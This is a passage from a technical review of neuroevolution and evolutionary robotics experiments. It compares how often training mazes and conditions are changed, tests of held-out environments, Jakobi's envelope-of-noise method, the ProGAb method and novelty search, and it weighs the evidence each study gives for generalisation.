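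They call the maze used for selection the "test maze" because the agents are tested in it, which can mislead readers who know machine learning. This report calls it the training maze. For their main results, they took the agent on the line of descent every 1,000 generations and measured its fitness in 20 newly generated random mazes. This is twice as many mazes as Edlund and colleagues used, which should make the result depend less on the particular mazes drawn.

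Joshi and colleagues write that frequently replacing the maze "confirms" that the agents do not adapt to one particular maze. Replacement makes such adaptation less useful but does not rule it out. The agents' performance in the 20 random mazes is better evidence.

They also tested the agents without selection. When they chose parents at random from the start, the agents never became any good at the task. In another experiment, they ran 64 populations normally for 45,000 generations, by which time the best fitness was 91.27%, and then began choosing parents at random. Within 1,000 generations, the highest fitness had fallen to 0.03%.

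The ability to navigate therefore lasted only as long as selection maintained it. Mutations kept altering the controllers, and without selection nothing removed the harmful mutations. This suggests a risk in keeping one environment for a long time, although the experiment was not about rotation. If an environment does not require a skill, mutations can destroy it before the next environment requires it again.

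The risk was probably small in these mazes. A strip with 26 randomly placed doors will contain doors to the left and right, and gaps of different lengths, so every maze required the same skills. The risk would be greater if, for example, one training environment had only left turns and the next only right turns. A population that spent 1,000 generations in each might have to evolve half of its behaviour again after every switch.

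### A new environment for every agent

Sheneman and Hintze (2017), in *Evolving autonomous learning in cognitive networks*, went much further and generated a new environment for every evaluation, so even agents in the same generation faced different ones. The aim was to find out whether the controllers, again networks of gates, could evolve to learn during their lifetimes.

The environment was a grid of 64 by 64 squares, with a seventh of the squares blocked at random. The agent started 32 steps from a goal. Each free square had an arrow pointing to the next square on a shortest path, and the agent could read the arrow under it. Its four possible outputs were connected to the four actions (forward, turn left, turn right, do nothing) in one of 24 possible orders. The agent wasn't given the order and had to work it out from the arrows before it could follow them reliably.

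An agent had 512 time steps with each order. Its fitness was

$$W=\prod_{n=0}^{23}\left(\sum_{t=0}^{511}\frac{1}{1+d}+b\right)$$

where d is the distance to the goal at time t and b is a bonus for reaching it. The product runs over all 24 orders, so halving the score under any one of them halves the agent's fitness. With a plain average of 24 equal scores, the same failure would cost only about 2%. The product ranks agents in the same way as a geometric mean, so Sheneman and Hintze, like Edlund and colleagues, selected for consistency. They chose each parent as the best of five randomly picked agents, which means that only the ranking mattered.

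Sheneman and Hintze ran 300 populations for 500,000 generations with each of three sets of gates. With ordinary probabilistic gates alone, no final agent reached the goal. With deterministic gates alone, 75 of the 300 did, but never more than five times. The third set added gates that could change their own probabilities in response to signals generated inside the controller. With this set, 225 of the 300 final agents reached the goal, about five times on average, and the best averaged nine. Performance fell when the researchers prevented the new gates from changing, which shows that the agents were using them to learn.

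No agent had met its grid before, so a memorised path could not have produced these scores. However, every agent trained on all 24 orders, so the experiment does not show whether the agents could have learned an order that was absent during evolution. Good scores on new grids also did not by themselves show that an agent had learned in the sense that interested Sheneman and Hintze. Of the 300 populations with access to the new gates, 56 evolved without using them. Instead of learning, these agents followed a simple rule, which was roughly to repeat the last action if the arrow pointed straight ahead and otherwise to rotate until they moved off the square. They reached the goal 4.89 times on average, against 5.33 for those that used the gates.

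Researchers who train agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, also change mazes frequently. In *HRM-Agent* (2025), one training maze gets ten new random walls and five new random doors at the start of each episode, and the doors then open and close at random. As with the evolved agents, the aim is to stop an agent from just memorizing one layout.

### How long to keep an environment

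The longer a population stays in one maze, the more time a specialised mutation has to spread. Suppose a mutation raises an agent's fitness by 10% in the current maze but has no value in others. In a population of 300 with the lottery that Edlund and colleagues used, a mutation that was not lost early would need about 60 generations to reach half the population and 120 to reach nearly all of it, so it could become common within 100 generations. If the maze changed every ten generations, fewer than three agents would typically carry the mutation when its advantage disappeared.

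A mutation that helps in every maze keeps its advantage when the maze changes, which is a reason to rotate mazes quickly. But few mutations help equally in every maze. One that is useful on average may be harmful in a particular maze, and the population can lose it if that maze appears while only a few agents carry the mutation. Fast rotation also keeps changing the direction of selection, so a population may not have time to build on one improvement before selection favours another.

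Giving each agent a separate environment adds another source of noise. Suppose agent A scores five points higher than agent B in any maze, and each agent's scores vary between mazes with a standard deviation of ten points. A always wins if both run the same maze, but only about 64% of the time if each runs a different random maze.

Other parts of Sheneman and Hintze's design limited the noise. All agents started 32 steps from the goal, and the arrows removed most of the difficulty of finding a way around obstacles. The main difficulty was the unknown order of the actions, and every agent faced all 24 orders. If the maze's layout had determined how hard the task was, drawing a separate maze for each agent would probably have added much more noise to selection.

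Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi (2017), in *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions*, directly measured the effect of the interval between environmental changes, although their controllers had to balance two poles on a moving cart instead of running a maze. Each controller had 50 trials, which varied in the slope and friction of the ground and the starting state of the cart and poles. The whole set of conditions changed at intervals ranging from one generation to 5,000, or never changed.

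Afterwards, Milano and colleagues measured performance under 1,000 random conditions. Changing the conditions every 10 to 200 generations during evolution gave the best results, with no significant difference among the intervals in that range. Changing them every generation was worse, and so was changing them every 500 generations or less often. With the best settings they found for each schedule, scores averaged about 760 out of 1,000 when the conditions changed every 100 generations and 710 when they changed every generation.

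One drawback of changing the environment often is that it requires more testing. Many evolutionary algorithms let parents compete with their offspring for a place in the next generation. While the environment stays the same, the algorithm can reuse the parents' old scores. When it changes, the algorithm has to test the parents again, which doubles the number of trials if each parent has one child. This extra testing can't fully explain the advantage of the 100-generation interval, because that interval also did better when Milano and colleagues compared runs with equal numbers of generations.

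One hypothesis is that populations need both new conditions, which give previously unimportant mutations a chance to matter, and enough stability for selection to act on them. In support of this, the study found that controllers changed most, in both genes and behaviour, when conditions changed every 100 generations. Populations that changed more also tended to perform better, with correlations of about 0.5. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a controller that learns to solve more trials has necessarily changed its behaviour, so a correlation would appear whatever had caused the improvement.

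Milano and colleagues also considered whether rotation works because a population eventually encounters unusually helpful conditions. They copied evolving populations into 100 different environments and evolved the copies for 500 more generations. Early in evolution, performance improved by similar amounts in all the environments, which is evidence against this idea.

The best interval also depends on the algorithm. Pagliuca and Nolfi compared five algorithms on another version of the pole-balancing task, with 20 trials for each controller. The table gives the average share of time the best controllers kept the poles up across 500 new starting states.

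| Conditions changed | SSS | CMA-ES | xNES | sNES | NEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.3% | 36.4% | 52.1% | 32.5% | 17.4% |
| Every 100 generations | 26.9% | 51.0% | 53.6% | 37.6% | 19.1% |
| Every 50 generations | 31.3% | 54.9% | 55.4% | 38.8% | 19.4% |
| Every 25 generations | 33.2% | 57.1% | 55.5% | 38.4% | 17.4% |
| Every 10 generations | 33.5% | 57.0% | 55.2% | 44.2% | 16.5% |
| Every generation | 15.1% | 45.5% | 56.7% | 48.3% | 16.6% |

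SSS, a simple algorithm that keeps the best individuals from among parents and offspring, did more than twice as well with a change every ten generations as with a change every generation. CMA-ES, xNES and sNES maintain a probability distribution over network weights instead of a population of individuals. Each generation, they draw new controllers from the distribution and shift it towards those that score well. NEAT evolves the shape of the network along with its weights, and the interval between changes made little difference to its performance.

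Changing the conditions every generation was clearly best for sNES, and at least as good as the intermediate intervals for xNES. Pagliuca and Nolfi had suggested that such methods might benefit because they adjust the distribution gradually, and so average over the conditions of many generations, which would make them less sensitive to one unrepresentative generation. This explanation is incomplete at best, because CMA-ES also adjusts the distribution gradually but did best with intermediate intervals.

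*Roadmap on biology in time varying environments* covers work on antibodies that describes a similar optimum. Cycling between sufficiently different antigens at an intermediate rate can produce generalist antibodies, which recognise a part that the antigens share, but cycling very fast or very slowly does not.

The 100-generation interval in the maze experiments falls within the range that worked best for Milano and colleagues. This is only weak support for it, because the pole-balancing controllers met 20 or 50 different conditions in every generation, while the maze agents met a single maze. Of the algorithms in the table, SSS is probably the closest to the one Edlund and colleagues used, since both keep copies of high-scoring individuals. SSS did better when conditions changed every 10 to 50 generations than every 100, so a shorter interval might have worked as well or better for the mazes.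 Each maze had 26 or more doors, so it was already a fair sample of what the generator could produce, and replacing it more often would have added less noise than replacing a short maze equally often.

In the maze experiments, each agent ran the current maze ten times to average out the randomness of its own gates. Running each agent once in each of ten different mazes would have taken the same number of trials and made specialisation harder. Using the same ten mazes for all 300 agents would have kept the comparison between them fair.

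### What the unseen mazes leave open

Control fitness shows that the agents' skill extended beyond the mazes used for selection. However, the control mazes came from the same generator as the training mazes, so both sets had one door per wall, a door signal that was always correct, and similar distances between walls. Agents could have come to rely on any of these features.

They could also have relied on less obvious regularities. If the generator places each door independently and uniformly along its wall, then after a move to the right the next door is to the left two times in three. This is because a door to the right of the previous one is more likely to be near the right-hand edge, with more room on its left. A controller could exploit this by remembering its last direction and trying the opposite one next. This would work equally well in the training and control mazes but fail in a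 shifted test where each door was a little further to the right than the one before.

Wider gaps between walls would also make a useful shifted test. The best agent's memory has no built-in time limit, but its gates make mistakes. A single gate that rewrites a bit correctly 256 times in 257 would preserve it about 96% of the time over ten steps, but only about 68% of the time over 100 steps. An agent might therefore read the door signal correctly and still lose it in a long corridor. The control scores would not reveal this if the control mazes had only short gaps.

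A larger limitation is that neither Edlund and colleagues nor Joshi and colleagues report a comparison with runs in which the maze stayed the same. Every run that Edlund and colleagues describe in their main text replaced the maze every 100 generations. The high control scores show that agents can evolve general navigation when the maze is replaced, but not how much replacing it contributed.

Replacing the maze every 100 generations may have contributed a great deal to the agents' generality, since it removed the advantage of adapting to a single maze. But a single fixed maze might also have produced fairly general agents. It would have had at least 26 doors, and the agents had little memory and unreliable gates, so storing one bit at each door may have been easier to evolve than anything that depended on the layout. This was also Baxter's second explanation for general learning. Deciding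 between these possibilities requires evolving agents in fixed and rotated environments for the same number of trials, then testing them in the same unseen environments.

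## Five ways of choosing training environments compared at equal cost

In 2011, Pinville and colleagues compared five methods of choosing training environments. They gave each method about the same number of trials, then tested the resulting controllers in environments that none of the methods had used. One method follows an idea about simulated training that Jakobi had tried on real robots in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997).

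### Keeping what matters and varying the rest

Controllers evolved in simulation often fail on a physical robot because they depend on something true only of the simulation. The usual remedy was to make the simulation more accurate. Jakobi instead suggested keeping it simple and varying its inaccuracies so that controllers could not depend on them.

The experimenter decides which few features of the real world the controller needs, such as how the wheels respond to the motors, and models those. Everything else in the simulation is filler and gets new random values in every trial. The modeled features also vary between trials, but only by about as much as the model is likely to be wrong.

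Fitness is an average over several trials, so a controller that depends on the filler cannot keep a high score. For example, if corridor width varies uniformly between 13 and 23 cm, a controller that works only in corridors narrower than 18 cm fails half its trials on average.

The values have to change between trials as well as within them. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and two colleagues added more noise to a simulation than there was in reality, and the extra noise was present in every trial. Controllers evolved that used this noise, and they failed on the real robot.

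The first test of the new approach used the Khepera, a wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors. The robot drives down a corridor, passes a lamp on its left or right, and at the T-junction at the end has to turn towards the side the lamp was on. Like the maze agents with their door signal, the controller has to remember one bit.

Jakobi simulated the T-maze as two separate corridors, because the robot's infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm and a T-maze is the same to the robot as a straight corridor almost everywhere. When the robot reached the end of the first corridor, the simulation moved it to the middle of the second, facing the wall. This left a solid wall behind the robot where a real maze has an opening. To stop controllers from using that wall, Jakobi randomised how the sensors responded to it. In some trials they gave high readings, in some low ones and in some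 pure noise. Jakobi also varied the side the lamp was on, the width and length of the corridor, the length of the lit stretch and the starting angle from trial to trial.

The corridor's dimensions and the starting angle came from continuous ranges, so a controller was almost never tested in the same environment twice. Each fitness score was the average over ten trials, and a run of about 1,000 generations included about three million trials. These would have taken more than 17 months on a physical robot but took about four hours in simulation.

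Jakobi then loaded one evolved network onto a real Khepera and ran 60 trials, 20 in each of three corridor widths, and the robot turned the right way every time. This was a held-out test, because the real maze had played no part in selection. The test conditions were also shifted from those in the simulation, since the real junction and motors differed systematically from the simulated ones and one corridor was 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulation. Sixty successes out of 60 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%. Because all the trials used the same network, they are weak evidence of how often the method produces a good one.

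In the second, harder task, a robot with a camera had to approach a white triangle and not a white square, under lamps that flickered at different frequencies. It reached the triangle in 195 of 200 real trials. Controllers from an earlier study, evolved directly on the same robot, had been about 80% reliable in carefully controlled lighting and failed completely under the flickering lamps.

Jakobi also used a different kind of network, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of random variation. Jakobi had first tried the networks from the earlier study, but repeated runs produced no reliable controller. The real trials began from the same four places as the simulated ones, so they did not test new starting positions.

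The failed runs illustrate that nothing useful evolves when there is more variation than the networks and the algorithm can handle. *Evolutionary robotics* mentions that the method also penalises controllers that are not robust to the noise, some of which might have performed better on the actual robot. Jakobi reports no control run in which the irrelevant features stayed fixed, so how much varying them contributed is as uncertain here as it was with the rotated mazes.

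### Five methods on one budget

Pinville and colleagues wanted controllers that could handle large changes in their surroundings. They defined a controller as optimally general if no other controller scores higher over the training and validation environments together, and if its average score in the held-out test is about the same as its average over those environments.

All five methods used a population of 200 neural networks, and mutation could change their connections as well as their weights. The first method scored every controller in one fixed environment. The second picked a few environments at random from the validation set at the start of the run and kept them. The third, named after Jakobi, made a new random selection every generation. The fourth scored every controller in every validation environment. The fifth was the paper's own method, ProGAb, short for "promoting generalisation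 ability".

The third method only partly follows Jakobi's, which drew new values for every trial, mostly from continuous ranges. The third method instead drew from a finite pool of 180 environments in one task and 30 in the other.

Each method had a budget of 3.8 million evaluations for the first task and 1.2 million for the second. An evaluation is one test of one controller in one environment. The table shows how each method used its budget.

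| Method | First task: environments per controller | First task: generations | Second task: environments per controller | Second task: generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed environment | 1 | 19,000 | 1 | 6,000 |
| Fixed subset | 10 | 1,900 | 4 | 1,500 |
| Subset redrawn each generation | 10 | 1,900 | 4 | 1,500 |
| All validation environments | 180 | 110 | 30 | 200 |
| ProGAb | 1, plus all 180 for one controller | 10,000 | 1, plus all 30 for one controller | 5,500 |

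The fourth method tested 200 controllers in 180 environments, which took 36,000 evaluations per generation, so it completed only 110 generations in the first task. ProGAb needed 380 evaluations per generation, nearly half of them to test a single controller in every validation environment.

Earlier methods, such as racing, already reduced the number of evaluations. Racing tests candidates in one environment after another and drops the poor ones as soon as there is enough statistical evidence against them. Pinville and colleagues objected that such methods make assumptions about the fitness function and are slow to tell two mediocre controllers apart, which their own multi-objective algorithm has to do constantly.

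### How ProGAb works

ProGAb adapts a technique that three of the same researchers had developed for moving controllers from simulation to real robots. As *Evolutionary robotics* describes it, that technique tests about a dozen controllers on the real robot during evolution and learns from them to predict which others would transfer well. ProGAb uses the same idea to predict performance in the validation environments.

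Before the run starts, one controller goes through all the validation environments, so that there is at least one measured score. Each generation then has five steps:

1. Every controller runs in the single training environment. The algorithm records its fitness and turns its sensor and motor values over the whole trial into a long string of bits, which represents its behaviour.
2. The algorithm compares this string with those of the controllers that already have a measured validation score, and uses the comparison to estimate the new controller's validation score.
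3. It also records how far the string is from the nearest of those measured controllers. This is the controller's diversity score.
4. One controller that does well in training and behaves very differently from the measured ones runs in all the validation environments. Its true score joins the record.
5. Selection uses training fitness, estimated validation score and diversity together, and mutation produces the next generation.

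The distance d between two controllers is the number of bits in which their strings differ. If G(c_i) is the measured validation score of controller c_i, the estimate for a new controller c is

$$\hat{G}(c)=\frac{\sum_i G(c_i)\,d(c_i,c)^{-2}}{\sum_i d(c_i,c)^{-2}}$$

The estimate for a new controller is an average of the measured scores that gives more weight to similar controllers. Suppose controller A solved 150 validation environments and controller B solved 30, and the new controller differs from A in 10 bits and from B in 20. A then has four times the weight of B, so the estimate is (4 × 150 + 30)/5 = 126.

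The estimate is an average of measured scores, so it can never exceed the highest of them. The algorithm can therefore discover that a controller is better than every one measured so far only by running it in the validation environments. The diversity objective is important because it keeps unfamiliar controllers in the population long enough to be measured.

The algorithm compares controllers on each of the three objectives separately instead of adding the objectives into one number. One controller beats another if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one, and the algorithm favours controllers that no other beats. A controller with mediocre training fitness can therefore survive if its estimated validation score is high.

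ProGAb can help only where general and specialised controllers behave differently in the training environment. In the example of the maze with ten junctions, the lamp-follower and the fixed list of turns make the same movements and get the same sensor readings during training. If their bit strings are identical, ProGAb must give them the same estimate, even though the lamp-follower solves every new maze and the fixed list solves almost none.

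### The T-maze with letters

The first task was a T-maze in which a wheeled robot had to remember two signals. At the start, with its motors off, it received the letter A or B and then, after a pause, X or Y. It then had to drive to the junction and turn left if the letters were A and X, and right otherwise. The correct turn earned three points for A and X and one point for each of the other three combinations, so a robot that always turned the same way got only half of the six available points.

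The 180 validation environments differ in maze size and in the robot's initial direction and exact starting position. There are also 180 test environments. For 20 runs of each method, the table gives the median number of validation environments that the best controllers solved and the number of runs in which a controller solved at least 150. The last column covers only successful runs.

| Method | Validation environments solved (of 180) | Successful runs (of 20) | Median evaluations to succeed |
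|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed environment | 3 | 0 | – |
| Fixed subset | 80 | 6 | 1.75 million |
| Subset redrawn each generation | 153 | 12 | 1.21 million |
| All validation environments | fewer than either subset | 1 | 2.59 million |
| ProGAb | 170 | 14 | 0.42 million |

With one fixed environment, the median run reached a perfect training score after 71,000 evaluations, less than 2% of the budget. The remaining evaluations did not improve generality, and the best controllers still solved only 3 of the 180 validation environments. This method never used those environments for selection, so they serve as a held-out test for it. The generalisation gap was about 98 percentage points.

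A perfect training score requires the correct turn after all four pairs of letters, so these controllers must have been using the letters and had not memorised a route in the strict sense. The environments differed only in size and starting position, which suggests that the controllers' driving, rather than their use of the letters, did not carry over. A robot that reaches the junction by a manoeuvre tuned to one starting angle will hit a wall or miss the turning from another, even if it remembers the letters correctly.

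ProGAb used the same single training environment and solved 170 of the 180, the most striking result of the comparison. Either its estimate of validation performance, as Pinville and colleagues intended, or its diversity objective could explain this. All five methods rewarded diversity, but the other four measured a controller's average distance from the current population, while ProGAb measured its distance from an accumulating record of past controllers. That is close to novelty search, which selects controllers for behaving differently from earlier ones. *Evolutionary robotics* lists many experiments in which novelty search did better than selecting for performance. Pinville and colleagues do not report a run with ProGAb's diversity objective but without the estimate, which would have shown how much each contributed.

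The advantage over the redrawn subset was smaller. Pinville and colleagues found it statistically significant (p < 0.04), but 14 successful runs is barely more than 12. ProGAb was clearly faster, reaching the threshold with about a third as many evaluations.

The paper gives two values for that threshold. It is 150 of the 180 environments in the caption to the table of successful runs, but more than 170 in the main text's discussion of the same table. The lower figure is almost certainly right. The median run with the redrawn subset ended at 153, so it is hard to see how 12 of the 20 runs could have passed 170, unless several reached that level and then fell back.

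ProGAb's median on the test environments was 150 out of 180, or 83%, compared with 94% on the validation set. The difference was not significant (p = 0.45), though 20 runs would not reliably detect a drop of this size. The test was also not especially demanding, because its starting places came from a range half as wide as the validation range, and its maze sizes and starting angles came from the same ranges as in validation.

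### Fixed or redrawn

The redrawn subset had nearly twice the median of the fixed one (153 against 80), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). Results varied so much between runs that 20 runs were too few to tell whether the two methods differ. The comparison also favours redrawing, because over 1,900 generations it would have trained on each of the 180 validation environments about 105 times, while the fixed subset included only ten of them.

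In *Methods for Evolving Robust Programs* (2003), Panait and Luke compared six ways of choosing training cases for genetic programming, including the two subset methods that Pinville and colleagues later used. They ran each method 50 times on each of four problems. In one problem, an artificial ant had to follow the Santa Fe trail from any square, facing any direction. Each ant trained on ten of the 4,096 possible starts.

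No method was best on all four problems, but the fixed subset was never in the leading group and came last of the six on the ant. Redrawing the cases every generation gave a better average result than the fixed subset on three problems and a slightly worse one on the 11-input multiplexer. Panait and Luke concluded that a fixed subset should not be the first choice when the aim is robust programs.

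They also tried giving every program its own random cases. This method had the best average of the six on the multiplexer but came fifth on the ant. The different cases make scores harder to compare, as a separate maze for every agent does. *Learning and evolution* (2023) describes a compromise for simulated agents, which gain varied experience from random starting states but are evaluated on a fixed set of states to separate effective controllers from lucky ones.

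Panait and Luke found selection bias in their own results. They kept the best program of each generation, chose the overall winner by its score on 100 further starts, and measured the winner on another 500. On the ant problem, winners from the fixed subset, the redrawn subset and the separate random cases all did significantly worse on the 500 than on the 100 used to choose them. To check whether 500 starts were enough, they also ran the ants from all 4,096 starts, and the six methods ranked in the same order.

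Neither comparison included a schedule between the two extremes, such as the 100 generations per maze used in the maze experiments. The pole-balancing results suggest that an intermediate interval might have done better than redrawing the environments every generation.

### When every environment is too many

At 3.8 million evaluations, training in all 180 environments was clearly worse than training in either subset (p < 0.00002), and only one run in 20 succeeded. With unlimited computing it would be the obvious choice, because the controllers could not over-fit to a subset of the validation set.

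This is probably because 110 generations are too few for evolution to build a working controller, let alone a general one. The subset methods had 1,900. The successful run took about 72 generations, so success was possible but rare. However, Pinville and colleagues found that no method's result differed significantly between the halfway point and the end of the budget, so going from about 55 generations to 110 made no detectable difference for this method. A much longer run might have helped, but we can't tell from this experiment how much longer it would need to be.

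The result therefore depends on the budget. With 100 times as many evaluations, the method could have run for 11,000 generations, and the ranking might have been quite different. The subsets did better because most of the 180 environments probably gave redundant information early in a run. A controller that cannot drive down a corridor fails in nearly all of them, so testing it in ten reveals as much as testing it in all 180.

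### A redrawn subset that over-fitted its pool

In the second task, the robot had to collect balls in an arena and carry them to a basket. It had sensors for walls, balls and the basket, and could carry one ball at a time. To score a point, it had to find a ball, pick it up, hold it until it found the basket, and then release it. Each trial had four balls and lasted 3,000 time steps. Controllers for this task were much harder to evolve than controllers for the T-maze. Even with one fixed environment, the best controllers collected all four balls in only 13 of 20 runs.

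The held-out results reveal a large difference between two of the methods. These are the median numbers of balls per trial:

| Method | Validation environments | Test environments |
|---|---|---|
| Subset redrawn each generation | 2.13 | 0.74 |
| ProGAb | 2.63 | 2.23 |

The redrawn subset method effectively trained on all 30 validation environments, because each was used at some point to select which controllers reproduced. The fall in its score from 2.13 balls in those environments to 0.74 in the test environments, out of a possible four, is therefore a generalisation gap. This gap of 1.39 balls was statistically significant (p < 0.005). ProGAb's fall of 0.40 was not significant (p = 0.11), and it did significantly better than all four other methods in the test environments.

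This is evidence that rotation does not prevent over-fitting if the environments come from a small pool. Four of the 30 environments were drawn every generation, so each was used about 200 times during the run, or once every seven or eight generations. Redrawing penalises a controller that fits only the current four environments, but not one that fits only the 30 in the pool.

The pool was also less varied than its size suggests, because its 30 environments combined 15 arrangements of the balls with just two starting positions. The arena size and the direction the robot faced at the start were always the same. A controller could therefore begin every trial with a fixed sweep across the arena that happened to work from those two positions, and redrawing environments from the pool, however often, would not expose this.

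The test set had 600 environments, with ten starting positions, four starting directions and a slightly larger arena. Pinville and colleagues do not dwell on this, but it makes the ball task a shifted test, so the fall in performance has several possible causes. The controllers may have adapted to particular arrangements in the pool, to the two starting positions used in training, or to the distances in the smaller arena. A larger pool from the same generator would address only the first cause. The others require a generator that varies the starting position and arena size. Testing the controllers in the original arena from new starting positions would have helped to separate the causes.

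Greater difficulty alone does not explain the loss, because ProGAb's controllers faced the same 600 environments and lost much less. ProGAb may have lost less because it measured only one controller per generation in its pool of 30 environments and roughly estimated the performance of the rest, which gave selection little chance to reward details that worked only there. This is a guess, and ProGAb's controllers may simply have been better at the task, although even they left nearly half the balls uncollected.

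In the T-maze, the pool of 180 covered the same maze sizes and starting angles as the test set and a wider range of starting places, so a controller that fitted the pool would probably do well in the test too. Jakobi's Khepera simulation used continuous ranges, so there was no finite pool to fit. Controllers could still have adapted to the limits of those ranges, but their success in the 11 cm corridor is some evidence that they did not do so for corridor width.

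### How rarely earlier studies tested generality

Both tasks came from studies that had not tested their controllers in new environments, according to Pinville and colleagues' table of twelve earlier papers. The T-maze extends a task from a 2002 study by Tom Ziemke and Mikael Thieme. The ball task comes from a 2010 paper by Stéphane Doncieux and Jean-Baptiste Mouret, who also co-wrote the 2011 comparison. In the 2010 paper, they scored each controller from three starting positions.

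Eight of the twelve studies tested their controllers in some new condition, but Pinville and colleagues found that most such work dealt with robustness to small changes, and only a few papers dealt with broader generalisation.

The table lists ten environments for Jakobi's 1997 paper, which is the number of trials used for each fitness score. Over a whole run, the Khepera simulation generated millions of different trials. Pinville and colleagues object to final tests on the training pool, partly in reference to that paper, but Jakobi's final tests ran on physical robots.

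Pinville and colleagues also count a 2008 study's validation environments as test environments. The study evolved vision-based controllers to avoid obstacles from four starting positions, then ran the whole last generation in four new situations with different obstacles. The researchers used the new scores to pick the best controller, so those situations were not a held-out test. At most seven of the twelve studies therefore had a proper held-out test. One of the other studies, by Antonio Berlanga and colleagues, let the training environments evolve along with the controllers.

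Little had changed by 2015 for controllers that learn during their lifetime. *Evolutionary robotics* reports that only a handful of papers had tested the learning abilities of evolved networks in situations outside the fitness function. It attributes much of the difficulty to the time each controller needs to learn in every situation, which it says makes this kind of evaluation impractical, especially with physical robots.

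## Controllers evolved in one maze or in a hundred, then moved to new mazes

Pinville and colleagues proposed a method that rewarded controllers partly for behaving differently from earlier ones. Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, scores controllers only on that difference. Several researchers have since tested whether controllers evolved with novelty search can cope with mazes or starting positions they did not encounter during evolution.

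### Selecting for new behaviour

Novelty search keeps the usual cycle of selection and mutation but replaces fitness with a measure of how unusual a controller's behaviour is. The experimenter first decides how to describe behaviour in a few numbers. In maze experiments these are usually the x and y coordinates of the place where the robot ends its trial. The novelty of a controller x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours:

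$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here μ_i is the i-th nearest behaviour in the current population or in an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. Suppose k is 3. A robot that stops 2, 4 and 6 units from the three nearest recorded end points has a novelty of 4. One that stops 20, 25 and 30 units from its nearest three has a novelty of 25, so it is more likely to reproduce, even if it ended further from the goal, which only determines when the run stops. The archive makes the search less likely to return to places it has already covered.

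Lehman and Stanley demonstrated novelty search in a simulated maze called the Hard Maze. The robot has wheels, six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest wall in different directions, and four that indicate roughly where the goal lies. A neural network turns these readings into steering and speed. With ordinary fitness, a robot scores higher the closer it gets to the goal in a straight line, so a robot stuck in the dead end just below the goal scores well. To do better, its descendants would first have to move away and score worse, so fitness-based runs usually stall. Novelty search soon exhausts the new places in the dead end and then favours robots that go elsewhere.

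Lehman and Stanley argued that searching for novelty builds up general skills. At first a robot can do something new by crashing into a different wall, but later it has to avoid walls, and then go through doorways, to reach anywhere new. The novelty formula doesn't guarantee this, because it uses only the robot's final position. A robot that replays a stored list of movements into an unvisited corner is as novel as one that gets there using its sensors. Testing them in another maze can distinguish the two.

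### From the Hard Maze to a larger one

In *Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration* (2014), Velez and Clune tested evolved controllers in a new maze to answer critics who regarded novelty search as little better than random search. They ran novelty search 50 times in the Hard Maze, kept the first controller that solved the maze in each run, and moved these 50 controllers to the Large Maze, which has sides of 450 units instead of 200. A robot that repeated the Hard Maze solution there would go right and up from the start and immediately hit a wall.

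Velez and Clune compared four groups of 50 networks:

| Group | Origin of the networks |
|---|---|
| Novelty | The first solver from each of 50 novelty-search runs in the Hard Maze |
| Fitness | The first solver from each successful fitness-based run in the Hard Maze |
| Random | Random weights and one hidden neuron |
| Random, equal size | Random weights, with as many neurons as the matching network in the novelty group |

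With ordinary fitness, it took 306 runs to find 50 solvers, a success rate of 16%. Each of the 256 failed runs lasted 2,000 generations with a population of 250, so together they used 128 million evaluations.

The random networks of equal size were included to check whether evolved networks explored more just because they were larger, but they matched the evolved networks only in number of neurons. Some evolved networks had feedback connections, which can serve as memory, while the random ones had none. The comparison therefore doesn't completely rule out an effect of network structure.

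In the first test, the controllers ran in the Large Maze without further evolution. The robots had no goal, and Velez and Clune measured how much of the maze they covered by dividing it into a grid of 450 by 450 squares and marking those on the robots' paths. The novelty group covered significantly more than either random group, but did not differ significantly from the fitness group. The random networks mostly stayed in the inner part of the maze, while the evolved ones also reached areas further out.

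This is good evidence that the evolved controllers had learned something that worked outside the Hard Maze, because a memorised route would have failed almost at once. But random networks are easy to beat. Many probably drive into a wall or turn in circles, so a controller that only avoided walls would cover more ground. The test also had no goal, so it couldn't show whether a controller could find a particular place in the new maze.

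The result is weaker evidence for novelty search specifically. Controllers evolved for fitness explored the Large Maze about as well, so the skill may have come from solving the Hard Maze by either method. This suggests that the main advantage of novelty search here was producing solvers far more often. It doesn't undermine Velez and Clune's case against the critics, since fitness-based evolution is not a random search.

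### Learning the new maze faster

Velez and Clune also measured how quickly each group improved with more evolution in the Large Maze. This tests how fast a controller adapts, not whether it works there immediately. A network could fail a held-out test in a new maze but need only a few mutations to do well there. Once selection takes place in the Large Maze, that maze also becomes a training environment and no longer counts as held-out.

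Each network seeded a population of 250, which evolved under novelty search for 50 generations, still without a goal. At every measurement, populations descended from the novelty group covered more of the maze than those descended from the simplest random networks. Their lead over populations descended from random networks of equal size was no longer significant at the last three measurements.

Velez and Clune also measured how far from the start the robots ended up, along the shortest open path. For populations descended from either evolved group, this distance fell during the first five generations. They attribute this to novelty search briefly favouring robots that stopped near the start, because that area was still unexplored. Selection can therefore quickly erode a skill that transferred well if the new environment temporarily rewards something else.

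In each of the last experiments, Velez and Clune gave the robots a goal at one of 14 positions around the start. They evolved each group with novelty search until a robot reached the goal or 2,000 generations had passed. The novelty group had a faster median than the simplest random networks at all 14 positions, and the difference was significant at ten. Of the other four, one was close to the start, where a robot needs little skill, and three were at the far edges of the maze, where runs took longest and gave the random networks time to catch up. Again, the novelty and fitness groups did not differ significantly.

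If the groups had been equally good, we would expect fewer than one of the 14 comparisons to reach significance by chance, so the advantage in learning speed is probably real. Velez and Clune suggest treating each goal position as approximately a different maze. This overstates how different the tests were, because the walls, the starting point and the 50 original networks were the same every time. If the evolved networks happened to suit the corridors around that start, they would have had an advantage in most of the 14 tests. The experiments therefore measured transfer to a single new maze, and Velez and Clune proposed trying others, with curved walls or narrow corridors.

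Shorten and Nitschke (2014), in *How Evolvable in Novelty Search?*, used more mazes to study how quickly populations adapt. They evolved populations in a variety of fairly easy mazes, selecting for either novelty or fitness, and then continued evolution in more complex ones. The following year they studied whether controllers would work in new mazes without further evolution.

### A hundred training mazes and ten thousand new ones

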